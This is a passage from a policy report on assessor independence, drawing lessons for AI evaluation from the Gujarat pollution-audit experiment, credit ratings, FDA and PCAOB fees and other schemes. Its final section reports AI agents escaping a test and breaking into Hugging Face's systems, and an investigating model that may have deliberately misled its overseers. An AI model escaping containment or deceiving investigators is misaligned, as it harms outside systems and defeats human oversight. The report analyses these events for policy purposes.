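- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeats got 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

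Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. For airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, auditors under the old rules reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but 59% of the rechecked readings were above it.

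| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Auditor assigned and paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particle readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. This was not simply because the new rules attracted better auditors. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in 2010, and they gave higher pollution readings at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Auditors still reported far too many particle readings just under the limit, so some false reporting continued.

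About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were polluting 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants under the old rules. The reduction was larger for water pollution (0.30), and for air pollution it was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the average effect came from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

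The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution. The Board's penalties explain this. The Board threatened closure or ordered the electricity cut off in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. A plant slightly above the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

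Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 a plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They call the estimate tentative. Among other gaps, it counts only the equipment plants bought to cut pollution, not the cost of running it.

### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing the plants' control over payment.

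Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform would have done little alone, and the model of leniency explains why. Random assignment makes a equal to b. Rechecks raise p, and better pay raises L, because an auditor with a good income has more to lose. With higher pay but no rechecks, auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant in return for future work. With rechecks alone, plants would still choose their auditors, and a reputation for leniency would win clients. With random assignment but no fixed fee, plants could push the price below the cost of an honest audit.

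Weaker evidence helps separate the effects of the different parts of the new rules. When accuracy pay began in 2010, the pollution levels that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Nobody randomised the timing, so this is evidence for accuracy pay only if nothing else changed for those plants then. Rechecks also seem to have had a separate effect. At plants still under the old rules, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a recheck.

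Of the experiment's changes, the higher fee probably had the least effect by itself. Measuring pollution properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making up the numbers, but the experiment raised the average fee by only 21,000. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit would have accepted the higher fee and kept inventing readings.

The researchers also arranged for some plants to get more government inspections. In preliminary results reported to the funder, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections roughly doubled from two to four a year and the Board cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated effect was about 0.1 standard deviations, so a modest benefit remains possible. The researchers suggest that too many steps separate an inspection from a penalty. A government that pays for more of its own AI tests could have the same problem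 if nobody acts on the findings.

Gujarat later changed its rules. According to 3ie, which part-funded the study, the Board approved changes in 2012, and its revised scheme of January 2015 cited the results. J-PAL, the research centre behind the experiment, says in its release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the new guidelines require random assignment and a second check on auditors' work, and describes these as "part of" what the study tested. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

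### When S&P began to charge bond issuers

A credit rating tells investors how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay the rating agencies to see these ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's and investors paying S&P.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Because Moody's kept charging issuers as before, a general improvement in the bonds cannot explain why S&P's ratings caught up.

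In an earlier summary with the same title, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about 20% of a rating category. This cut the interest on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it high fees or whose issuers had the most to gain from a better rating. This pattern is the most persuasive part of the study, because a general change in S&P's methods would have affected the other bonds too.

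The study isolates the effect of who pays much better than the Gujarat experiment does, because S&P changed its source of income and nobody introduced random assignment or rechecks at the same time. But S&P chose when to switch, and the study compares its ratings with Moody's rather than with later defaults, so in principle S&P could have been too harsh before 1974. The effect was also fairly small. S&P had a reputation to protect among investors, who would eventually find out which borrowers defaulted, whereas a Gujarat auditor ran little risk of being checked.

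Newer studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the problem persisted after the 1970s. In one, the ratings of an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Another examined one agency's ratings of packaged debt before the 2008 financial crisis. The team that later monitored the ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that had issued them, and the gap between the two teams' ratings predicted later downgrades.

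Changing the payer does not guarantee accuracy, however. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli 2020, unpublished draft) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Regulation makes some investors hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so those who want high yields also want generous ratings. Customers of AI developers could be in the same position if a law required them to buy only certified systems. A hospital that had already chosen a chatbot would want it to pass. An insurer is a safer choice of payer, because it loses money when it underestimates a risk.

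Ownership can bias an assessor even if fees do not. Two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. In a 2015 working paper, *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds of companies in which the two firms had important holdings. The difference was bigger for larger and longer-held investments. A rule against taking fees from developers would not prevent this kind of conflict, so AI evaluators also need to disclose their own investments and those of their backers.

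### Rotation and higher pay

Limiting how many years an assessor may serve the same client and paying assessors more are common remedies that leave the client in charge of hiring.

Even before the experiment, Gujarat barred audit firms from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were common. The rule makes any one client worth less to an auditor, but a reputation for leniency still attracts new ones. The experiment covered only one market and did not vary the limit, so it does not show that rotation is useless. When Congress was preparing its 2002 accounting reforms, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation for companies' financial auditors, but Congress left it out.

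Rotation also has a drawback, because each new auditor has to learn the client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing, a regulator could assign auditors for longer than a year. Longer assignments would probably suit AI, because an evaluator that has spent weeks learning how a developer runs its models could use that knowledge on the next release. There is also less reason to replace an evaluator quickly if it did not win the job through leniency.

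The evidence on pay is consistent with the Gujarat researchers' reasoning. A study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires during a crackdown on corruption found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. There is still good reason to give AI evaluators more money, since it might let them hire better staff and run more tests, but on this evidence it would not make them more candid unless somebody checked their work.

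### What carries over to AI

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues looked at alternatives to having the developer pay and found little empirical evidence on them, in AI or elsewhere. They suggested insurers, regulators' pools, business customers and industry levies as possible payers, but declined to recommend any until there was more research. Goyal, Cen and Ho's access experiment, described earlier, varied what an auditor could see, not who paid the auditor.

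In Gujarat, the same assessors gave quite different reports when their incentives changed. That is encouraging for AI, because its current evaluators could not be replaced quickly. It is harder to say whether the same reforms would work for AI.

Random assignment needs several assessors who could each do the job. The Gujarat sample had 42 working audit firms in 2009, all certified to measure the same pollutants. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised AI safety evaluation employs only a few hundred people full-time, and the organisations specialise further. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on deception. If only two organisations can run a demanding biological test and one is busy, only one is left to assign. A regulator could still choose the assessor, which would prevent the developer from shopping for a lenient one.

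The small number of developers strengthens an evaluator's incentive to be lenient. An audit team in Gujarat working at its limit of 15 plants a year lost about 7% of its work if it lost one plant, and it had hundreds of others to approach. An AI evaluator with five equal clients would lose 20%, with few replacements. However, the developer would also find it hard to replace the evaluator, which raises b. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have more reputation to protect, but cite recent American experience as a sign that this is not enough without oversight.

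Developers' control over access is a bigger obstacle, and METR admits that it gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with them. In the model, V could also be the value of seeing the developer's next system, so an evaluator could still lose V by reporting honestly, even after a pool had taken over the fee. Random assignment and a central pool would remove that risk only if the developer also had to give every assigned evaluator the same access.

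Plants in Gujarat faced closure if they did not submit an audit, yet about 30% submitted none each year, under both the old and new rules. The effect on pollution was smaller among plants that did submit, which suggests that the dirtiest plants under the old rules were avoiding audits. Where AI testing is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result could likewise refuse its assigned evaluator.

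Rechecks in Gujarat were simple because everybody agreed on what to measure, where and how, and the law set the limit. AI evaluators often disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability, and scores vary from run to run. Suppose two honest runs of the same test each vary by 5 points around the true score, and a lenient assessor adds 3 points. The difference between one report and one recheck would then vary by about 7 points by chance, so a rechecker would need about 22 pairs to be reasonably sure of the bias. A recheck would also need a frozen copy of the model, because providers sometimes update a model during an evaluation or, when they are busy, substitute a weaker version without saying so.

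The design of a test may also make it lenient. An evaluator that gives a model too little time or poor tools will honestly report that the model failed to do anything dangerous, and a rechecker who repeats the procedure will agree. The second team should therefore design its own attempt. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, checking the roughly 166 outside evaluations cited in the 75 system cards would have meant about 33 rechecks. Any bonus should also reward accuracy, as Gujarat's did, rather than the number of faults found. Kalkar and colleagues would prohibit extra pay for finding more failures.

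Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person commissioning a report secretly changes the thing under inspection and sees whether the inspector notices. Doing this with pollution would cause harm, but a public institute could train an AI model with a hidden fault and send it to evaluators along with ordinary models. The institute would then know which model was faulty. An evaluator might miss the fault through lack of skill, so the useful comparison is between the same evaluators' reports when the developer hires them and when a pool assigns them.

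If leniency were as common as it was in Gujarat, and the reform worked as well as it did there, such an experiment would need about forty evaluations under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes the evaluations are independent of one another, which is optimistic because a handful of organisations would carry them all out. The evaluators would also have to be unable to tell planted faults from real ones, and to believe that their future work depended on what they reported.

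## How other industries have paid for shared testing and oversight

The Gujarat experiment was too short to show whether a funding rule survives a change of government or a fall in the number of customers. Several American schemes have run much longer. Drug companies pay the regulator that reviews their medicines, and listed companies pay for the oversight of their auditors. The federal government tested computer products free of charge and later handed the work to laboratories that manufacturers pay. Chip makers shared a publicly supported laboratory, and banks and local governments share warnings about cyberattacks.

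### Drug-review fees

Until 1992 taxpayers alone paid for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines. The agency had too few reviewers, and a typical new drug waited more than two years for a decision. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) allowed the FDA to charge drug companies, and the FDA promised faster decisions in return. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years and last did so in 2022.

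The FDA does not charge each company what its own review costs. According to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* for the year to September 2025, a formula in the law sets a revenue target, R, by adjusting the previous year's figure for inflation, workload and new staff. Companies that already sell drugs provide 80% of R through a yearly charge on each product, and companies with new applications provide the other 20%. If the FDA expects A full-fee applications and P products, the charges are:

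- Application fee = 0.2R/A
- Yearly product fee = 0.8R/P

The FDA's target for prescription drug fee revenue in 2025 was $1.479 billion. Companies paid the equivalent of 68 full application fees, at about $4.3 million each, and about $404,000 for each of 2,781 products. The FDA pools the money and says the fees are "not a fee for service", so a company with a simple application pays as much as one whose application takes twice as long to review.

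This design removes one incentive for the FDA to be lenient. A company owes the application fee when it applies, whatever the FDA later decides. Each approval adds a product to P but leaves R unchanged, so the FDA earns nothing extra by approving a drug.

Many applicants pay no fee. In 2025 the FDA waived or excepted the equivalent of 51 full fees, mostly for drugs that treat rare diseases and for small firms making their first application. The year before, more applications were exempt than paid. The companies that do pay cover the difference. Congress chose this cross-subsidy, and the FDA publishes the numbers every year.

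Company fees paid for 77% of the $1.76 billion that the FDA spent on drug review in 2025. Fee collections grew from $329 million in the program's first five years to $5.26 billion in the five years to 2022. To keep fees from replacing taxes, Congress lets the FDA collect them only if it also spends at least as much tax money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. That minimum was $288 million in 2025, and the FDA spent $399 million. The rule has stopped Congress from withdrawing tax funding, but it does not require that funding to grow with the FDA's workload, so the companies' share has risen.

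The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The FDA's usual goal is now to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of urgent ones within six. BIO (2026), the biotechnology companies' trade association, credits the fees with largely ending the "drug lag", the delay before medicines already on sale abroad reached Americans. BIO represents companies that profit from quick approval, but independent economists also found large benefits. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of no more than 56,000.

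The best-known evidence of harm concerns the FDA's review deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to later need a severe safety warning or be withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA officials disputed the data. The GAO had found little change in the overall rate of safety withdrawals, 3.1% for drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5% for those approved from 1993 to 2000. The finding does not show that reviewers favoured companies because they paid, since a tax-funded agency with the same deadlines might also have hurried its decisions. However, the deadlines exist because the companies wanted faster reviews in return for their fees.

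The *Primer* from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, describes the FDA's fee programmes as five-year agreements that pair industry's money with performance goals. Companies cannot choose their reviewer, but they help decide how the fees are spent. Until 2002 the law did not let the FDA spend the fees on monitoring approved drugs for harm, and Congress did not lift the remaining limits until 2007. Applicants wanted quick decisions and had less interest in paying to find faults after approval. AI developers who negotiated a testing facility's budget could easily have the same preferences, and monitoring would then be the first activity to run short of money.

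Another weakness of the FDA's drug fees is that Congress must renew the authority to collect them. In 2022 it did so on the last day before that authority expired. *US FDA Collects 'Majority' Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that the FDA had to use some of its reserves while it asked companies to pay promptly. The law now adjusts the fees to keep between 10 and 14 weeks of spending in reserve. The current authority ends on 30 September 2027.

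### The PCAOB's support fee

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies must pay a fee to fund the PCAOB, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. This oversight makes lenient audits more likely to be exposed, but auditors still have an incentive to please the companies that hire them.

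The fee depends on a company's size and not on how difficult its audit is. According to PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, company i pays:

fᵢ = F × wᵢmᵢ / (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …)

where F is the total that companies must pay and mᵢ is the company's average market value in the previous year. The weight wᵢ is 1 for an ordinary company and 0.1 for an investment fund. SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Funding*, published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2003, explains that many funds own shares in companies that already pay, so a full charge would reach the same investors twice. Ordinary companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing, and neither do funds worth $500 million or less.

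Companies owed $280.3 million in 2026. If the weighted values added up to $70 trillion, an invented figure, a company worth $3.5 trillion would pay about $14 million, a $1 billion company about $4,000, and a $1 billion fund about $400. When the first bills went out, Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reported that over 8,500 companies would receive notice, that nearly two-thirds would pay $1,000 or less, and that the largest 1,000 ordinary companies would pay 87% of the total. With a few narrow exceptions, an auditor is not allowed to sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that has not paid.

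There is fairly good evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits. Because some foreign governments refused to admit the inspectors, *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) could compare foreign auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

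The PCAOB has also had a leak similar to that of AI test questions. Between 2015 and 2017, current and recently departed PCAOB employees gave staff at the audit firm KPMG confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG then reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined it $50 million in 2019.

The PCAOB's legal protections from politics did not stop the House of Representatives from voting to abolish it. It is a private non-profit corporation, and the *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025), which opposed its abolition, points out that it gets no money from Congress and that its fees legally "shall not be considered public monies". On 22 May 2025, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*, the House passed a budget bill by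 215 votes to 214 that would have moved the PCAOB's work to the SEC. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd rule wall in Senate* (2025) adds that the bill would have barred the SEC from collecting the support fee, the main source of income for that work. The plan failed because a Senate official ruled that it needed 60 votes instead of a simple majority.

The SEC already approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its board, and it made large changes without any new law. It cut the support fee by 18.4%, from $374.9 million for 2025 (SEC, 2024) to $306.0 million for 2026 (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026). In the Newsfile release, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that the fee "functions as a tax". Board members had proposed cutting their own salaries by 20% (CFO Brew, *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed*, 2026), but the final budget cut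 the chair's by 52% and the others' by 42%. The White House budget office also applied the automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB and held back $20.6 million, even though the fees are not public money.

A week after approving the budget, the SEC named a new chairman and three new members to the PCAOB's five-seat board. The new board proposed dropping a rule that made the largest audit firms employ an outside expert to examine their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August 2026 it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). *Reading Between the Lines*, a 2026 National Law Review commentary, suggests that a new SEC group may take over the PCAOB's enforcement work.

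The effect on audits is not yet clear. In the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, the acting chair said that inspections would continue at recent levels with 817 staff, 47 fewer than before. Still, collecting its own fees would give an AI testing fund little independence if a politically appointed body approved its budget and chose its board every few years.

### Free evaluation of trusted computers

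In 1983 a security centre at the US National Security Agency (NSA) published criteria, known as the Orange Book, for commercial computer products that would handle government secrets. Grades ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1, which required a formal mathematical specification of the design. NSA staff evaluated products for free, but manufacturers paid for their own engineers and documents, which could be expensive.

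The government had good reason to pay because it was an important customer for these products and relied on the ratings itself. But free evaluations produced a queue, and each one could take years, so manufacturers were often selling a newer version by the time a rating arrived. Microsoft released Windows NT 3.5 in September 1994, and version 3.51 was already on sale when the NSA gave 3.5 a C2 rating, one of the lower grades, in mid-1995. The NSA tried to reduce the problem by training manufacturers' own staff to vouch for updates to products it had already rated. Demand was also weaker than manufacturers had hoped. A 1987 policy required federal agencies to have C2-level protection on shared systems by 1992, but agencies often bought unrated products anyway.

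By then, Britain had begun to license private laboratories that manufacturers paid. The US adopted a similar scheme in 1997, when the NSA and NIST set up a partnership to oversee it. Accredited commercial laboratories test the products at the manufacturers' expense, and government staff check the laboratories' reports. This allowed capacity to grow without a bigger public budget, but evaluation could still be slow. Windows NT 4.0, which a commercial laboratory evaluated, got its rating in late 1999, more than three years after its release.

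Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that the change had made the ratings less reliable. Under the Orange Book, he wrote, the evaluator worked for the party that relied on the result, whereas a manufacturer that pays for the evaluation will look for the most lenient laboratory. Random assignment removed this incentive in Gujarat. The American scheme later adopted standard requirements and tests for each kind of product, which leave laboratories less room for leniency, though manufacturers still choose the laboratory.

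A state institute that tests AI models for free could develop the same kind of queue, and sooner, because developers replace their models faster than Microsoft replaced Windows. Charging developers would help pay for more testers, and the government could still assign the testers.

### SEMATECH

In 1987 fourteen American chip makers, including Intel and IBM, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH because Japanese companies were taking their markets. It had its own production line in Austin, Texas. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year and the members roughly matched it. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Because of these limits, a member with sales of $40 million paid 2.5% and one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Members also lent engineers, who made up more than half of the technical staff.

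The US chip industry recovered its lead in the early 1990s, but the consortium's part in this is uncertain, since a trade agreement with Japan and the success of Intel's processors also helped. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, studied the narrower question of whether membership changed how much companies spent on their own research. They considered that membership might raise this spending if companies had been spending too little because rivals would copy the results, since the consortium would commit them to spending more, or lower it if they had been solving the same problems separately and could now share the work.

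SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, was founded in 1987 with federal support. Irwin and Klenow compared its members' research spending, as a share of sales, with that of other American chip makers before and after that year. Members cut their spending by about $300 million a year in total, roughly three times what they paid in dues. Irwin and Klenow concluded that sharing research instead of duplicating it best explained the cut. That suggests the consortium made research more efficient, but it weakens the case for the subsidy, because companies that save money by cooperating have a reason to pay for it themselves. The members seem to have agreed, since SEMATECH stopped taking federal money after 1996 and continued on their dues.

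Members were generally larger and older than non-members, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of membership from the effects of size and age. If the estimate is right, developers that share a testing facility may cut their own testing budgets by more than they pay in. Those cuts would be harmless where both teams would have run the same benchmark, but would make models less safe where an internal team would have found faults that the facility missed.

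Companies outside the SEMATECH consortium complained that taxpayers were helping their competitors. The loudest critic, T. J. Rodgers, who ran the smaller chip maker Cypress Semiconductor, objected that the minimum fee favoured large companies and that equipment makers with SEMATECH contracts served its members first. SEMATECH admitted only American-owned firms, so in 1988 it turned down an American subsidiary of Hitachi. Some members also became unhappy when SEMATECH shifted its money from production methods towards suppliers of chip-making equipment. Micron, LSI Logic and Harris had left by 1994.

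Rodgers's complaint about the equipment makers is the most relevant to AI. A company outside a testing consortium could probably manage without a discount, but it would be much worse off if the few specialists who can run a biological test had already committed their time for the year to members.

### Information-sharing centres

In 1998 a presidential directive encouraged industries that run critical systems, such as banking and electricity, to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). When a member reports an attack, the centre's staff remove the member's name and send the technical details to the other members. This continuing service resembles AI monitoring more than a drug review does.

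The financial industry opened its information-sharing centre, FS-ISAC, in 1999. At first it attracted mainly large institutions, and from 2003 the US Treasury paid about $2 million to extend its alerts to the rest of the industry. FS-ISAC then charged members by tier. In the 2010s, a small bank could join for a few hundred dollars a year, while the largest institutions paid about $50,000 for more detailed analysis and more user accounts. Basic alerts were free. Large banks had good reason to accept this, because a criminal who breaks into a small bank can use that access to attack its partners.

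Members can pay their fees and still share little information. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) uses an economic model to show that companies that share information can get the same protection for less money, but that each is tempted to rely on what the others spend and report. Fees alone don't remove this temptation, so a centre also needs to require or reward reporting.

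The Multi-State ISAC, a cybersecurity centre for state and local governments, is part of the non-profit Center for Internet Security. Federal money let it serve more than 18,000 organisations, many of them small towns and school districts, without charging a membership fee. In March 2025 the federal cybersecurity agency cut about $10 million a year from this funding, and it let the agreement end on 30 September. The non-profit said it had been spending more than $1 million a month of its own money to keep services running. It then introduced paid membership, with fees based on each organisation's budget. Small towns with no security staff probably need the centre's warnings most, but they are also among the most likely to drop out.

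A centre for AI incidents would have more trouble getting members to report than the banks did. A bank's warning is usually about a criminal, but a developer's warning may be about a fault in its own product that customers, regulators and lawyers would want to know about. Removing the developer's name would help little in a group of five companies, since the others could probably guess who sent the warning.

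### Four smaller schemes

Kalkar and colleagues draw lessons for AI from the PCAOB and from four other schemes:

| Scheme | Who pays | Who controls the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled-person reviews of UK financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator orders the review, and either it or the firm appoints the reviewer | Usually starts only after the regulator has a concern |
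| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, jointly | One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, both independent of the sponsors | Needs both sponsors to keep paying |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms | Meta, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million over six years | Trustees must agree before a member's contract ends early | Needs one company to keep topping up the trust |
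| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | The brands that sign it, on a sliding scale | A shared secretariat and country programmes | Brands join voluntarily |

The Health Effects Institute provides the best evidence that industry funding need not discredit research. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed two large American studies that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The institute had a separate team reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 the team broadly confirmed the findings, even though car makers, which might have preferred a different answer, provided half of the institute's core funding.

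Meta's trust shows how much one company can provide voluntarily. Its initial $130 million works out at nearly $22 million a year, about twice the reported budget of the US government's AI testing centre. Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta cannot take back money it has already paid, but the trust cannot make it pay more.

### What changes when there are only a few payers

The drug and audit fees are easy to enforce because a company that does not pay loses something it needs. The FDA will not accept an application until the fee is paid, and a listed company without a clean audit opinion may lose investors. AI developers would lose nothing comparable by refusing to pay a testing fee if they can release a model without outside evaluation. A government could sue for the money, but it would collect it more reliably if developers had to pay before releasing a model.

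Funding is also less secure when each payer contributes a large share. The PCAOB's 1,000 largest payers each provided less than 0.1% of the fee on average, so none could damage the budget by refusing to pay. If five developers split a facility's cost equally and one stopped paying, the facility would lose 20% of its income. That would cover more than ten weeks of spending, about the minimum reserve the FDA tries to keep.

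Income from individual tests would also be much less predictable. In 2024 the FDA expected the equivalent of about 70 full application fees and received about 53, so application income fell 25% short. Total collections missed the target by only 0.1%, because yearly charges on existing products brought in more than expected. If applications arrive independently, the typical random variation is about 12% for an average of 70 a year (√70/70), compared with about 35% for an average of eight AI models a year. An AI facility therefore has an even stronger reason than the FDA to use a two-part tariff and raise most of its money from the yearly charge.

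A developer that paid a third of an AI facility's costs would also have more bargaining power than a single drug company has with the FDA. Drug companies negotiate with the agency mainly through trade associations, and one company that disliked the terms would have limited influence. The developer could ask on its own for faster tests or a narrower scope, and the facility's managers would know how much funding they would lose if it left.

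Even the facility's published forecasts could reveal developers' release plans. The FDA can announce how many applications it expects because nobody can work out one company's plans from a total of 70. But if the facility forecast eight AI tests, each developer could subtract its own and learn roughly how many models its rivals were about to release. The facility could avoid this by basing its charges on the previous year's revenue and publishing the number of tests only after the models are on sale.

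## Payment arrangements at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

AI developers and their outside assessors have no published payment formula like the one drug companies follow when they pay the FDA, so they negotiate each engagement separately. The developer may pay a fee, give free use of its models, or pay nothing. Enough is public about five engagements to compare them. Their payment terms differ considerably, but in all five the developer decided most of what the assessor could see.

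### FrontierMath

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch launched in November 2024. OpenAI commissioned about 300 problems and owned them. It could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch said it would hold back. Epoch did not name OpenAI as the funder at launch because its contract prevented this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model.

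That announcement came on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper. In January 2025 a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

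A computer marks the answers, so Epoch had little room to be lenient. The problem was that OpenAI held the questions. Even if it kept its promise, it could measure its progress on the benchmark while developing a model and choose the settings that scored best. Google and Anthropic could not, and until December their customers had no reason to suspect a difference. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. Epoch suggested that OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and perhaps an earlier and smaller set of problems, so the gap is not evidence of cheating.

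Epoch does not publish the price of the contract. The deal gave OpenAI a private way to measure its models and a striking result for its launch, and it gave Epoch the money to build a benchmark that it has since used on many companies' models. Earlier disclosure would have done little harm to either organization and would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part.

### OpenAI's general terms

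OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes the terms the company usually offers outside assessors. Under these terms, OpenAI offers all assessors compensation as direct payment, free credits for using its models, or both, though some decline it. No payment depends on the results.

That last rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor can still hope for another contract, which was enough to make auditors lenient in Gujarat. The rules on publication are stricter. OpenAI reviews and approves what assessors publish, citing confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts attached to the post let an assessor use its work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals nothing confidential, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes unreleased models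 and their outputs, the assessor's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. Read literally, this contract would require an assessor to get permission before telling readers what OpenAI had paid it. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people would still be using the model.

METR takes no fee for its evaluations, but developers still have some control over what it publishes. METR (2026) opened its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with a warning that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Similarly, each of the several companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

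### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR accepted no payment for the work, according to CNBC (2026). OpenAI initially gave the investigators two days on site, then extended this to six.

The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) cites a TIME report that the investigators in the inquiry used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied. They spent the credits on GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. This cost roughly $330 per agent investigated.

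Three people could not have read the material in the time they had. Reading the messages alone, at a minute each, would have taken them about ten working weeks. The credits therefore replaced labour on an unusual scale. The investigators used about $22,000 of credits per person per day on site. OpenAI's own researchers use around $600 of AI tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

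Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because AI had done so much of the reading. He complained that the AI's analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, since a version of it had taken part in the attack. The Next Web points out that the same company was the subject of the inquiry, funded it and supplied its main tool.

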